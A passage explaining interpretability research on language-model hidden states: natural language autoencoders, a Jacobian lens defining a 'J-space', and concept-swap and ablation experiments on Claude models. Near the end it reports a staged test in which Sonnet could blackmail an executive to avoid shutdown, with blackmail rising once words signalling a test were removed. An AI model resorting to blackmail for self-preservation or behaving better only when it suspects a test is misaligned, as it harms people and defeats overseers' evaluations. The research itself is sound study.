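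A convincing test would combine several of these controls. Suppose a researcher teaches the target, but not the describer, that an invented restaurant called Marlow's serves no meat. The target then reads a text that mentions only the restaurant's name. Given the target's hidden states, the describer should identify Marlow's as vegetarian more often than a model that reads only the text, and more often than it does when given hidden states from a copy of the target that never learned the fact. If it passes both comparisons, the fact is in the target's hidden states. An accurate description doesn't show that the target uses the fact, so the researcher must also change that content in the hidden states from "vegetarian" to "steakhouse" and check whether the target stops recommending Marlow's to people who don't eat meat.

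### Editing a description and turning it back into a hidden state

A newer method makes this kind of intervention possible. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together, one to turn a hidden state h into a description and the other to turn the description back into a hidden state ĥ. Training minimises the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², so a description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse.

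The final descriptions let the second model recover 60–80% of the variance in the hidden states. Before the main training, both models had learned from ordinary summaries of the text up to the chosen token, and that stage alone gave 30–40%. A summary of the input may therefore be enough to produce a good part of the result. The descriptions also contain false details, such as a king who isn't mentioned in the text but belongs to the right dynasty. Such details may still help the reconstruction because they point to the right topic.

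To test whether a description affects the answer, the researchers used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of Claude Opus 4.6's hidden state at the line break mentioned a rabbit, the word that normally ends the second line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, then turned the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states. They scaled the difference between these states and added it to the model's state at the line break.

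When the edit was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although it worked only about half the time. This is evidence that the description identified something that can influence the model's output. But "mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the edit may have forced a word into the line instead of changing a plan for the rhyme. The researchers acknowledge that the edit didn't produce a fully coherent new plan.

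### Reading words without a describer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a hidden state makes the target model more likely to write, either immediately or later. The method doesn't use a describer, so it avoids the problem of the describer's knowledge. The paper applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

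A Jacobian is a table that gives the effect of a tiny change in each number of one list on each number of another. Here the first list is the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t, and the second is the last layer's hidden state at the same token or a later one, t′. The researchers averaged these tables over tokens and 1,000 varied prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

To translate a hidden state h into words, the method multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales the result, and applies W_U, the table the model normally uses to turn its last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to one context and keeps a general tendency to produce a word such as "spider".

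This gives each word its own direction at every layer. There are more words than dimensions, so these directions may cover the whole space. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of states that are sums of a small number of word directions, usually up to 25, with positive weights.

The J-space is compact, but it isn't one short summary of a text, because every token has its own J-space contents at each layer. These contents were meaningful from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. In that range, a typical hidden state had about 25 active word directions, which accounted for at most 10% of the variance beyond a random control. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were visible in the J-space at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were visible after it had read the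 first few, so it seems to have represented the category rather than the individual words.

### What changed when the researchers swapped words

In one test, researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden states, leaving everything perpendicular to those two directions unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, similar swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

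The "ant" direction might have partly encoded the answer "6", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swaps of answers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number.

They also tested, on 90 prompts, how much of a concept's influence passes through the J-space. They found a direction for each unstated concept without the lens, by averaging hidden states over other prompts that implied it. They then split each direction into a J-space part, which contained about 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder.

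| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer came first |
|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row resembles Pearl's direct effect because it changes one route while holding the proposed mediator fixed. Most of the remainder's influence evidently passed through the J-space at later layers.

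Some of the J-space's advantage follows from its definition, since the lens selects directions for their average effect on later output, and other directions would be expected to have less effect. However, the researchers built the lens from general prompts and did not train it to make these swaps succeed, so it is less open to the criticism that a search just found a direction that produces the desired answer. The predicted answers are also quite specific, such as the number of legs on an ant.

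Whether the model relies on a J-space word depends on the task. While Sonnet read passages in Spanish, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, so the model can use the same decodable information for one task without relying on it for another.

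Removing J-space contents more broadly had similarly uneven effects. The researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Over the widest range, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. Summaries and translations became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. But Sonnet could still classify sentiment and find answers in a passage almost as well as before. A verdict on a restaurant review may therefore not need these word directions, but it could still depend on a summary the lens doesn't detect.

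The researchers also removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a staged scenario where Sonnet could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The share of runs in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and its blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. Its suspicion thus affected its behaviour, but it still refused in most runs without those words.

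Anthropic, which conducted the study, invited outside experts to comment on it. Two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They helped develop the theory that inspired the work, in which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. They wrote their commentary after several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Anthropic changed the study partly in response to their questions, so the commentary is closer to peer review than to an independent replication. *J-Space*, an outside explainer, tries to reproduce a small example of the lens on an open model. A stronger check would repeat the comparison between the J-space part and the remainder on several open models, whose hidden states other researchers can change.
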